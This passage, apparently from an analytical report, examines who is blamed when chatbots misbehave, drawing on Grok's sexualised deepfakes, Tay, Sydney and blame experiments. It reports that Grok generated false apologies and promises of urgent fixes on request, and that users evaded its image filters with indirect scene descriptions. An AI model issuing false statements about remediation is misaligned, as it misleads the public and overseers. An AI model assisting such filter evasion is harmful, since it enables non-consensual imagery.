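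Musk responded to the UK's investigation by accusing the country of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom had sent its questions to X and xAI, but some X users put the regulator's concerns to Grok, which some headlines had described as apologising for the images. Lyons (2026) reports in *UK communication regulator Ofcom takes aim at Grok* that the chatbot's replies expressed support for "efforts to ensure compliance" and stated that xAI was talking to regulators.

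### What testers found after the restrictions

The restrictions of January 2026 probably ended the flood of images from Grok's account on X, but they didn't completely stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters found Grok still produced them even when the user said the subject hadn't consented. In those cases, a filter didn't have to infer the lack of consent from the picture, because the request stated it.

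A further test on 9 March helped persuade an Amsterdam court that the company's measures were inadequate. On 26 March the court ordered the company to stop, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply, according to Clubic. The court acted on evidence of what Grok did after the repair, whereas the company had asked people to trust its account.

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women were still on Grok's website, including some of the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were stylised and others looked like photographs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covers the same investigation. The problem went beyond the company's failure to remove existing images after a ban on making new ones. WIRED also found that users were getting around the restrictions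 by describing a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Clubic adds that guides to these methods were circulating openly.

According to InternetUA's summary, ChatGPT and Claude blocked comparable requests immediately. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Claude isn't primarily an image generator, but it weakens any claim that such misuse is unavoidable. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity to the standard of an R-rated film, and the product had a "spicy" mode. A general ban on nudity is easier to enforce than a policy that permits some sexual images, because the company doesn't have to distinguish invented people from real ones or consenting adults from everyone else.

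Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, and X deleted some related posts for breaking its rules. As in January, but on a smaller scale, the company removed what an outsider had found. This helped the women in those images, but not people whose pictures no journalist had noticed.

None of these tests measured how many images Grok was still making, so they can't show how far the total fell. In preliminary findings published in June, Canada's privacy commissioner saw no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. The commissioner also concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate safeguards from the start.

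### Where the official investigations stood in December 2026

In January, Ofcom promised to progress its investigation "as a matter of the highest priority". At the start of December the case was still open, and Ofcom hadn't issued the provisional notice that must come before a finding against X. In October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, setting aside the duties that specifically protect children. It made no finding on those duties and said it might return to them. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw, or to block the site in the UK.

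The EU's investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) had no outcome either. The DSA makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main questions as whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand.

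Most critics in January demanded an end to the images, and X could respond by blocking some of them. The regulators are also asking what the company did before launch, and filters added later cannot change that.

Vergnolle, who has studied the case for a forthcoming paper, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. If the Commission agrees with her, X will no longer be able to leave a chatbot out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate product.

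She also cites a Washington Post report that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. This is another possible process fault, which outsiders learned about from internal documents. Hiring more people would cost money every year, while the January restrictions mainly hurt the company by somewhat reducing use of a popular feature.

X has already received one DSA fine, of €120 million, for breaking transparency rules unrelated to the images. The US government has joined Musk in seeking to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Vergnolle reports intense US pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly. This may be one reason to doubt that the Grok investigation will end in a large penalty, though a case involving sexual images of children is harder to present as an attack on free speech.

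Public anger over Grok helped to produce a new law. EU governments and the European Parliament were already revising the bloc's AI rules, and they added a ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to every company that offers such a tool in the EU, including firms that nobody had criticised. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from these tools. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

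Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed a new ban when it hadn't yet enforced the rules it already had. The criticism seems fair for X, whose case has lasted most of a year. But the DSA rules she wants enforced apply to very large platforms, while the ban also covers small "nudify" apps.

The financial risk to the company is modest for its size. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. In May it told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for current legal claims, including some over Grok, or about 0.04% of the merged company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion. The controversy may also have had commercial benefits. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report from March that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If this unproven suspicion is correct, the company may have gained from the early outrage, and only legal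 action could turn the scandal into a loss.

### Whether the company or the user is at fault

Victims have sued xAI in several courts. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over sexualised images of herself, and others brought a class action in March. In one US lawsuit, which Techdirt quotes, a woman says her stepfather used a photograph of her at age 11 to make more than 7,000 abuse images with Grok. She alleges he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. A High Court claim in London tests whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. xAI still faced multiple lawsuits in September, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises*.

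Police have also arrested users, in some cases after reports from X. On 14 July, xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February. According to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), this appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. By September, xAI had sued several users.

The complaint is xAI's best case that users are to blame. It alleges, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM*, that the man opened accounts under false identities and uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children. When Grok refused some of his requests for sexual images of an apparent child, he allegedly reworded them. According to the complaint, xAI's systems detected this, and the company reported him to the US clearing house for such material, which led to his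 arrest. His criminal case was pending when xAI sued.

xAI's terms of service forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children. The company says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. If these figures are right, xAI did more than issue warnings. A person who deliberately makes abuse images of a child is also plainly at fault, whatever the company did. Such users don't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because they chose what to ask for.

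Techdirt replies that xAI is suing someone for using its tool much as the company had enabled and Musk had promoted. The comparison needs care, because Musk put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini, which is very different from abusing a child. But he did draw attention to how readily Grok would undress people when others were already complaining about it. In Vergnolle's view, the company deliberately left Grok without guardrails, either by removing them or by never building them.

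The complaint also weakens xAI's defence. It alleges that the man carried on until at least 18 February, about a month after the company restricted image editing. He may have been exceptionally persistent, and the complaint doesn't state how many images Grok made for him, but Grok's safeguards let him keep trying for ten weeks.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how useful they were. In the lawsuit over the stepfather, the woman alleges that xAI reported him in February but sent only the original, innocent photograph. She says that the company then failed to respond when the police asked for the thousands of images Grok had generated, and that these would have helped them identify him sooner. No court has tested her claims, but they suggest that how quickly and fully xAI helps investigators is a better measure of its performance than how many reports it makes.

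xAI's argument about determined users fits the South Carolina case much better than the events of January. Most people who asked Grok for a bikini picture at that time didn't need false identities or carefully reworded prompts. Grok usually did what they asked, in public and on a huge scale, and xAI could have seen this by looking at its own chatbot's account. The users were at fault for their requests, and xAI was at fault for leaving the feature in place while the results accumulated. Mock jurors in some experiments shift fault from an AI system to its user, but nothing about the users' fault cancels the company's.

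The lawsuit against the South Carolina man could also shift the cost of victims' lawsuits from xAI to its users. According to Techdirt, xAI argues that its terms of service oblige him to cover its costs if his victims sue the company. One man is unlikely to be able to pay much, so the immediate effect may be mainly to deter others. But if courts accept the argument, xAI could try to recover such costs from other users too, and it would then have less financial reason to make Grok safer.

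## Whom news reports and users name when a chatbot misbehaves

The women whose photographs Grok altered had to name a defendant before they could sue, but journalists and people posting online can blame the chatbot, its users, its maker or nobody in particular. Researchers have studied whom they blame in only a few cases, most closely in Tay's.

### Who got the blame for Tay in the news

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues collected 56 stories about Tay from 13 Spanish- and English-language online newspapers. Three coders sorted the stories by frame, the angle from which a story presents an event. The five frames, which earlier researchers had found common in political news, were conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. The coders also recorded whom each story presented as responsible and whom as harmed. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91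 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Half of the stories used the responsibility frame, and almost three-quarters tried to find a culprit. 40% of the stories blamed Twitter users, and 17%, only nine or ten stories, blamed Microsoft. A third of the stories attributed the trouble to an organized attack by users, 18% to the interaction between people and the software, and 14% to a failure in Tay's code.

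A third of the stories presented Tay as the victim, sometimes as a "baby robot" that users had abused. Only 12% presented women or the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted as its victims, and none discussed the law.

These newspapers mostly didn't blame Tay, although many headlines elsewhere called it a neo-Nazi. The two findings are compatible because a headline can call Tay a Nazi while the article explains that trolls made it one. Neither description puts much blame on Microsoft.

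Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the coverage was inconsistent about responsibility and tended to favour business interests. They point out that many stories repeated Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack, and that 21% repeated remarks about chatbots from a conference speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. This is fairly weak evidence of bias, since users had manipulated Tay and a reporter could have written that without relying on Microsoft. The small number of stories about the people Tay insulted is better evidence, because that omission is harder to explain by the facts of the case.

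The researchers describe the sample as running from April to November 2016, but Microsoft had withdrawn Tay and apologized in March. If the dates are right, the sample leaves out the first week of coverage, when reporters knew least about the cause. We also can't use it to determine what made Microsoft withdraw Tay, since all of these stories came out afterwards.

### How Twitter users described Tay

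For *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each by a different person, from 23 March to 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, then compared their impressions to catch what either had overlooked. They didn't count how many tweets fell under each theme, so their study doesn't show how common each view was.

Some users saw Tay as a victim and blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general for corrupting a naive program. One asked why Microsoft should apologize when Tay "just held up a mirror" to what people find funny. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. One of them did name the company, writing that Microsoft had created "the new Ultron", after a villain in Marvel's comics and films.

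Neither view gives Microsoft much to correct. A user who thinks society ruined Tay has no complaint against the company, and a user who fears that AI will take over the world has a complaint too broad for its engineers to act on. Caroline Sinders, by contrast, blamed Microsoft for a design flaw, which implied a remedy. Neff and Nagy also quote her, but as a critic, not as part of their sample. Because they looked for tweets about Tay's behavior and character, they may have missed users who made the same point about Microsoft without describing Tay.

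Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's behaviour came from its designers, its program and its users together, which they call "symbiotic agency". They also suggest that people treat a chatbot as a character with its own will until it does something embarrassing, and then quickly look for someone else to hold responsible. The tweets that described Tay as a victim fit this pattern, but those that described it as a threat don't, because their writers still saw Tay as acting on its own.

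Sympathy for Tay also put some pressure on Microsoft, but it worked against correcting the fault. When Microsoft's staff began to edit Tay's tweets, users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay and asked them to stop and undo the changes, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025). Some Bing users made a similar demand seven years later, when Microsoft restricted Sydney.

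A person who names only the chatbot in a tweet may still think the company is responsible. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people what they thought of different apologies from chatbots for mistakes such as a mixed-up time zone or an invented article. When they explained their views on responsibility, many distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. They had time to think, and the mistakes were much milder than Tay's, but their answers suggest that angry posts leave out distinctions their writers could make if asked.

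### Responsibility in news about automation

Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, took a much broader sample. They searched Austrian news from 1991 to 2018 for articles on robots, algorithms, artificial intelligence and automation, drew 1,500 at random and coded the 1,176 that were relevant. In 161 of these articles, they found 296 responsibility claims, in which a speaker either held someone responsible for a problem or called on someone to deal with it.

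| Party held responsible | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Business and industry | 44.6% |
| Politics | 23.3% |
| Society and advocacy groups | 14.5% |
| Science and education | 7.4% |
| Individuals | 6.8% |
| News media | 2.0% |
| Courts | 1.4% |

Companies are named most often here, whereas the stories about Tay named Microsoft less than half as often as they named Tay's users. But people from business made 66 of the 132 claims about industry, while journalists made 27 and civil society groups only 9. In 37 cases the speakers were talking about their own responsibility. A car maker that calls safety its own responsibility is hardly being blamed, and may be hoping to keep regulators away.

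The two studies also measured different things. Brantner and Saurwein counted claims rather than stories, included calls for future action, and drew more than half of their articles from coverage of robots. They counted only people, groups and organizations as responsible parties, so an article that blamed only "the algorithm" would have counted as making no responsibility claim. Their figures therefore can't show how often the press blames machines.

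Of the articles that mentioned a risk of automation, 68% made no claim about who was responsible. Among all articles, the share with such a claim rose to one in four by 2018, compared with about one in seven over the whole period. Articles about algorithms were five times as likely to contain one as articles about robots. Austrian journalists were apparently getting used to asking who was responsible for software several years before most of their readers had used a chatbot.

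### Coverage of Sydney and Grok

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of blame for Sydney or Grok. The available research is about neighbouring questions.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the roles that news reports gave AI before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common. The method also counted harmless technical phrases, such as saying an AI "can learn", and didn't specifically look for human-like product names or pronouns. Still, the increase suggests that journalists were already used to reporting a program's output as speech when Grok's scandals began.

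*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examined five news articles about Grok's sexualized images, all from 7 to 9 January 2026. Its coders marked each technology that helped people make or spread the images, but did not record whom the articles blamed. This method counts companies that a headline about Grok can easily leave out, including the app stores that distributed it. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store.

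One of the five articles was a Reuters report headlined "Musk's AI bot Grok limits some image generation on X after backlash". The headline names the owner but presents the company's decision as the chatbot's. A coder who checked only whether the headline named Musk would miss this.

The headlines about Sydney varied in the same way. In a sample in the Columbia Journalism Review, one quotes Bing's chatbot as wanting to be alive, and another is about "Microsoft's new ChatGPT AI" and its "unhinged" messages. The second names Microsoft, which ran the chatbot, although ChatGPT was OpenAI's product. AllSides' *Bing's New AI Bot Issues Strange Responses, Threats to Journalists*, an informal comparison of news outlets, found that sources across the political spectrum treated the replies as disturbing but not very surprising for a developing technology, a view that puts fairly little blame on anyone.

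### The apology that a user requested

On 28 December 2025, Grok made a sexualized image of two young girls. Around the new year, a user of X told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and it produced a letter to the "Community" that expressed deep regret, described a "failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* reports a second reply, to someone who had been complaining to Grok for days, that used the corporate "we": "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

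Several newsrooms treated these replies as admissions by the company. A Reuters headline began with "Grok says" and attributed the images of minors to lapses in safeguards. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) lists The Guardian, The Hill, Yahoo News and local NBC and CBS affiliates among the other outlets that quoted Grok as apologizing.

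Another user then asked Grok for a "defiant non-apology," and it wrote, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Others had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish character from *Star Wars*. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, observes that anyone who heard both the apology and the defiant reply from one person within 24 hours would doubt that person's honesty. Both replies are unsurprising from a language model, because it tends to give people the kind of text they ask for.

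The company had made no such apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that a search on 2 January of posts by Grok, xAI, Musk and X's safety team found no official acknowledgement. Reporters who wrote to xAI got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". When X's safety team finally made a statement on 3 January, it blamed the users who had prompted Grok and offered no apology, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

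The promise of an urgent fix also seems to have been empty. The following Tuesday, WIRED counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress on Grok's account in under five minutes. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* cites this count and argues there was no evidence anyone at xAI thought the safeguards had failed.

### Whose voice a chatbot's apology is

Reporters had some reason to think that a post from Grok's account could come from xAI, because six months earlier, in July 2025, xAI had used the account to apologize for the posts praising Hitler. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) said only that the apology posts "appear to be an official statement" rather than text the chatbot had generated, and its headline had both the company and the chatbot apologizing. A human rights organization that reposted the article changed the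 title to *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025).

xAI made it harder to tell who was speaking through Grok's account by posting its own statement there. The wording does little to identify the speaker. In mid-January 2026, X wrote, "We remain committed to making X a safe platform for everyone", which The New York Times (2026) quoted in its report on the new limits on Grok. The "we" in this company statement reads just like the "we" that Grok had produced two weeks earlier.

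The circumstances of a statement are more useful than its wording for judging whether it came from the company. The January letter was a reply to a stranger who had asked for an apology, and a different request got the opposite attitude. The letter gave no cause beyond a vague failure of safeguards. The July statement was unprompted and described particular instructions in xAI's code. xAI also announced that it had removed those instructions, a claim people could hold it to later. None of these signs is conclusive, so a reporter would still need someone at the company to confirm a statement.

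A company may be responsible for what its chatbot says without having chosen the words, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's advice. Similarly, people can hold xAI responsible for publishing Grok's fake promise of repairs, but that promise is not evidence of what xAI knew or planned. A journalist who quotes Grok on xAI's intentions is reporting only what a language model generated when asked about them.

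### Whether the headlines protected xAI

Parker Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, argues that "Grok says" headlines let Musk and his executives avoid answering for anything, because readers assume that somebody at xAI has found the problem and is working on it. Molloy had also complained about the coverage of Grok's Hitler posts. In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, she argued that the press had turned Sydney into a story about a lovelorn AI when it should have been about Microsoft's poor testing.

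Other critics largely agree. Orland objects to treating Grok as its own "spokesperson". Lorenz compares the practice to quoting the headlines in Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal. The research overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the danger that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It adds that demands to punish the AI, for instance by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, make the same mistake about who is in control.

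The critics are right that the headlines misinformed readers, but it is less certain that this helped xAI. Readers who took Grok's letter for a company statement would have believed that xAI had admitted a failure and a possible breach of US law on child abuse images. The false news of a fix may have calmed some readers, but the false admission probably made others angrier. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

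Many of the stories also named the people in charge. Newsweek and CNBC wrote of "Elon Musk's Grok". Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) opens with Musk's X, which it describes as a top site for such images. The Financial Times had Grok add clown make-up to pictures of X and xAI executives, then published the pictures and named the executives. Molloy could fairly reply that "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes" still has the chatbot doing the apologizing, but readers of that headline at least knew whose product it was.

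*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the official action that quickly followed in several countries. Brazilian legislator Erika Hilton asked prosecutors and the data protection authority to investigate X and suspend Grok. Germany's media minister accused Grok of breaking EU law. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, while some of the misleading headlines were still online. But in the United States, the tool kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

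This shows that the headlines didn't stop regulators, but regulators are the readers least likely to be misled. Ofcom has to identify a legally responsible service before it can open a case, whoever the newspapers blame. The critics' argument is stronger for ordinary users and advertisers, who have no such procedure, but there is no evidence about them yet. A content analysis of the January coverage could show how often the press named Grok, xAI, Musk or users, and whom it held at fault. It couldn't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription, or which complaints worried xAI's managers, who might have been more concerned about a letter from a regulator than about headlines naming Musk.

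Naming the company also doesn't determine what people blame it for. In its statement, X accepted a role as the platform that would punish offenders. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objects that this presents Grok as a neutral tool whose users bear all the responsibility. A headline could therefore name X and report the statement accurately but still direct readers' anger at the users, much as the coverage of Tay did.

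Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Lorenz quotes, had some sympathy for reporters who had asked xAI for comment and had only Grok's reply to print. They could also have reported xAI's refusal to comment. Molloy suggests the headline "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Ars Technica had already opened a headline with "xAI silent" on 2 January, although it still wrote in the article that Grok had "admitted" to making the images.

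## Experiments on how people divide blame between an AI system and a company

Psychologists have run experiments on how people divide blame between an AI system and the people behind it. Volunteers read a vignette, a short story in which an AI system does something wrong, and say how much each party is at fault. If two groups read stories that differ in only one detail, that detail probably explains any difference in their answers. The coverage of Grok doesn't allow such a comparison because real news stories differ in too many ways.

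Many of these experiments study mind perception, the degree to which people credit an AI system with agency (planning and intention) and experience (feeling). According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people think AI systems have moderate agency and little experience. A chatbot with a name and a sense of humour may seem to have more of both, and so attract more blame.

Blaming the chatbot more helps the company only if it lowers the company's share of the outrage, called *s* in the invented example of a choice between repairs. Experiments can't give the real value of *s*, but they can test whether blaming the AI tends to lower it.

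### Blame for the AI alone

The result most favourable to the scapegoat argument comes from one of the oldest studies, Shank and DeSanti's *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (2018). It used seven real events in which the media had portrayed AI software as doing something immoral. In one, an AI judge of a beauty contest was called "racist" because it had picked mostly light-skinned winners. Participants read a version of an event either with or without the violation.

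Participants who read about a violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly than those who didn't, but they did not think worse of the organization, the programmers or the users. If people react to chatbot scandals in the same way, a scandal could damage the chatbot's reputation without damaging the company's.

However, this result concerns only the difference between the two versions. Participants may have given the organization the same moderate blame rating in both. Also, only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred, and people who aren't sure that a beauty contest was unfair have little reason to ask who trained the judge. Far fewer people would doubt that it was wrong for Grok to praise Hitler, so the public might look harder for someone responsible in that case.

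Shank and DeSanti also told some participants about the AI's algorithm. This information marginally increased the impression that the AI had a mind, and people who perceived more of a mind judged the AI's behaviour to be more intentional and more wrong. The result gives little support to the hope that explaining how a chatbot works will remind people that programmers built it and redirect blame to its makers.

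### Shares that have to total 100%

Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, tested directly for scapegoating, which the paper defines as one party being blamed less as blame shifts to another. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, a photo service's AI labelled pictures of a user's African American friends as "gorillas". Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had on a 7-point scale and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

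People who rated the AI's mind one point higher assigned the AI 3.81 percentage points more of the responsibility, on average, and the company 2.95 points less. Someone who rated the AI's mind at 4 would typically give the AI about 11 points more than someone who rated it at 1, and the company about 9 points less. The shares assigned to the programmer and the government didn't change significantly. Joo also reports a separate figure for the effect of perceived experience on the company's share, but this is probably a copying mistake, because the figure and its margin of error are identical to those for the AI.

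The four shares of blame had to total 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. If someone thinks a company deserves six units of blame and its AI one, the company's share is 86%. If a friendlier description of the AI raises its blame to two units, the company's share falls to 75%, although the person thinks just as badly of the company. Joo's first study can't distinguish this effect from a real softening towards the company. It does show that most of the reduction was in the company's share, although the programmer's share could have fallen equally.

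The study also can't show whether people blame an AI because they think it has a mind, or credit it with a mind because they have already decided to blame it.

Joo's second study dealt with both problems. In it, 163 people read about an AI that had given important people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored news. One version of the vaccine story described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay (unrelated to Microsoft's chatbot) who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. The other version described it as just a program. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate 7-point scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

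The personal details made people blame the AI more, by about two-thirds of a point, but did not make them blame the company less. If anything, people blamed the other parties slightly more too, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The study provides no evidence of scapegoating, but it was small enough to miss a modest fall in blame of the company, and a technical problem meant that many participants read only one story.

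The third study went back to having participants divide responsibility into shares totalling 100%. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown a violent cartoon to a three-year-old, and this time the story spelled out what the company, the programmer and the company's AI management team had each done. For half of the participants, the AI was named Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They assigned Tony a larger share of responsibility than the other half assigned the nameless AI, and they assigned the company a smaller share than the other half did.

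This is weak evidence. The difference for the company was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts differences in just one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .09, which isn't significant by the usual standard. Joo also hadn't predicted which party would benefit from scapegoating. And telling people that an AI can make intentional decisions goes well beyond giving it a name, because it nearly tells them that the AI is responsible.

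The studies therefore found less blame of the company when participants had to divide a fixed total of blame, but no reduction when they rated each party separately. Joo suggests that separate scales may have made it harder for people to distinguish the parties' roles. A simpler explanation is that when shares must add up to a fixed total, giving more blame to the AI leaves less for the others. In all three studies, the AI received less blame than the humans involved, even when it had a name and a hobby. Participants didn't take the personal details very seriously either, rating the mind of the AI described as having a dog at only 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.31 for the plain program.

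Separate scales are probably a better model of public outcries than shares of a fixed total. A person can be furious with both Grok and xAI, and anger at one doesn't have to reduce anger at the other. Shares are more realistic when something is limited, such as the space in a headline or the damages in a lawsuit.

### Blaming the developer as well

A larger set of experiments also used separate scales and found no sign that blaming the AI protects the developer. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, a firm's AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the others, a hospital's AI system classified Taylor as a non-urgent patient, and she either received treatment after a long wait or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its "user" (the firm or hospital that deployed it)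 deserved.

The system gave either no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as Taylor being a woman. An ordinary reason did not change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory reason increased blame of the developer most, the deployer somewhat, and the AI hardly at all. A death mainly increased blame of the hospital.

This is nearly the opposite of what Shank and DeSanti found. The difference between the stories might explain why: it isn't obvious that anyone intended a machine to pick light-skinned winners, but when a machine's stated reason for rejecting someone is that she is a woman, it sounds as if somebody gave it a rule. The line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Trump likewise pointed to a human author. If this explanation is right, evidence of a human decision increases blame on a company more than the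 offensiveness of the output does. Some of the disagreement could also come from the questions, since one study asked about wrongness and the other about blame.

Lima and colleagues then sorted participants' explanations of their ratings. People who wrote that the AI had made the decision or was to blame rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on the 7-point scale than others did. They also blamed the developer about a third of a point more. People who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended to blame the developer slightly less. Both differences in developer blame are the opposite of what the scapegoat argument implies.

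One possible reason is that some participants saw the AI and its developer as roughly the same thing, as in the shorthand reading of "Grok is antisemitic". Another is that they treated the developer like a boss who answers for a subordinate. Some participants may also give high ratings to everyone, which would make blame of the AI and blame of the developer rise together even if the two were unrelated.

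Reminding people of the company may shift less blame onto it than critics of "Grok says" headlines hope. In all three studies, participants who mentioned the developer or deployer when they explained their rating of the AI blamed the AI less, but they blamed the developer more in only one. Thinking about the people behind the AI seems to have reduced blame for the AI more than it increased blame for those people. However, these participants brought up the developer themselves, and a headline that names xAI might affect readers differently.

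Lima and colleagues also asked who had a duty to make sure that the decision was right. Participants consistently assigned less of this duty to the AI than to the developer or the deployer. In the first study, on a scale from 0 to 6, the average was 2.7 for the AI and about 4 for both the developer and the deployer. People can therefore blame a machine for what went wrong and still expect humans to fix it. People who name only the chatbot in public complaints may be making the same distinction.

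### A robot, a company and an employee in the same story

Some experiments ask people to judge a single party instead of dividing blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the weather either made people seriously ill or washed the danger away. Each participant read one version and judged only Jarvis.

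Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee, which suggests that they readily treat a company as something that can be at fault. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either the company or the employee. More surprisingly, they blamed a robot that had knowingly caused illness less than a robot that had taken the same risk without making anyone ill. Stuart and Kneer call this the "inverse outcome effect".

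Their preferred explanation is that real harm makes people look for someone who can properly answer for it. When nobody has been hurt, people can freely blame a robot because the blame has no consequences. If this is right, the opposite of the escape reading holds in serious cases. People would blame a chatbot when it says something silly, but look for the company when someone dies. The lawsuits over chatbots and deaths fit this idea, though plaintiffs have to name someone who can be sued in any case.

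The experiment doesn't confirm the explanation, because it didn't measure whom participants blamed in the robot's place. The difference between the harmful and the lucky robot was also only just significant (p = .047). The evidence that people blamed a harmful robot less than a harmful company is stronger.

Stuart and Kneer point out that if an AI system learns from human blame, and people blame it less when it does more harm, it could learn to take greater risks. Companies that train chatbots on users' clicks may have some reason to worry about this, but a thumbs-down usually reflects what a user thinks of an answer before anyone knows what harm it will do.

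*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on a much larger set of experiments with 5,904 people, also reports that delegating work to AI tends to centralize responsibility "up the chain of command". This makes sense if a human subordinate would otherwise have taken part of the blame. A manager who replaces an employee with software can no longer say that the employee was careless, and so is more exposed to blame.

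### Mock jurors and the share that the AI cannot keep

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning that an AI can't be held responsible changes how much people blame it. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors, and each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, a scammer cloned a woman's voice and faked her kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from an AI system. The other two were about a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

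After brief training on what counts as legal fault, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. The experiment produced 389 usable records, each with one juror's answers about one story, and jurors gave the AI some fault in 97. They blamed it most often in the manuscript and deleted-data stories (nearly 40% of records), where the company had also contributed to the harm, and least often in the diet plan story (about 10%). Some jurors blamed the AI instead of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and declined to blame its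 maker separately. Others said the AI was at fault but could do only what its deployer had taught or allowed it to.

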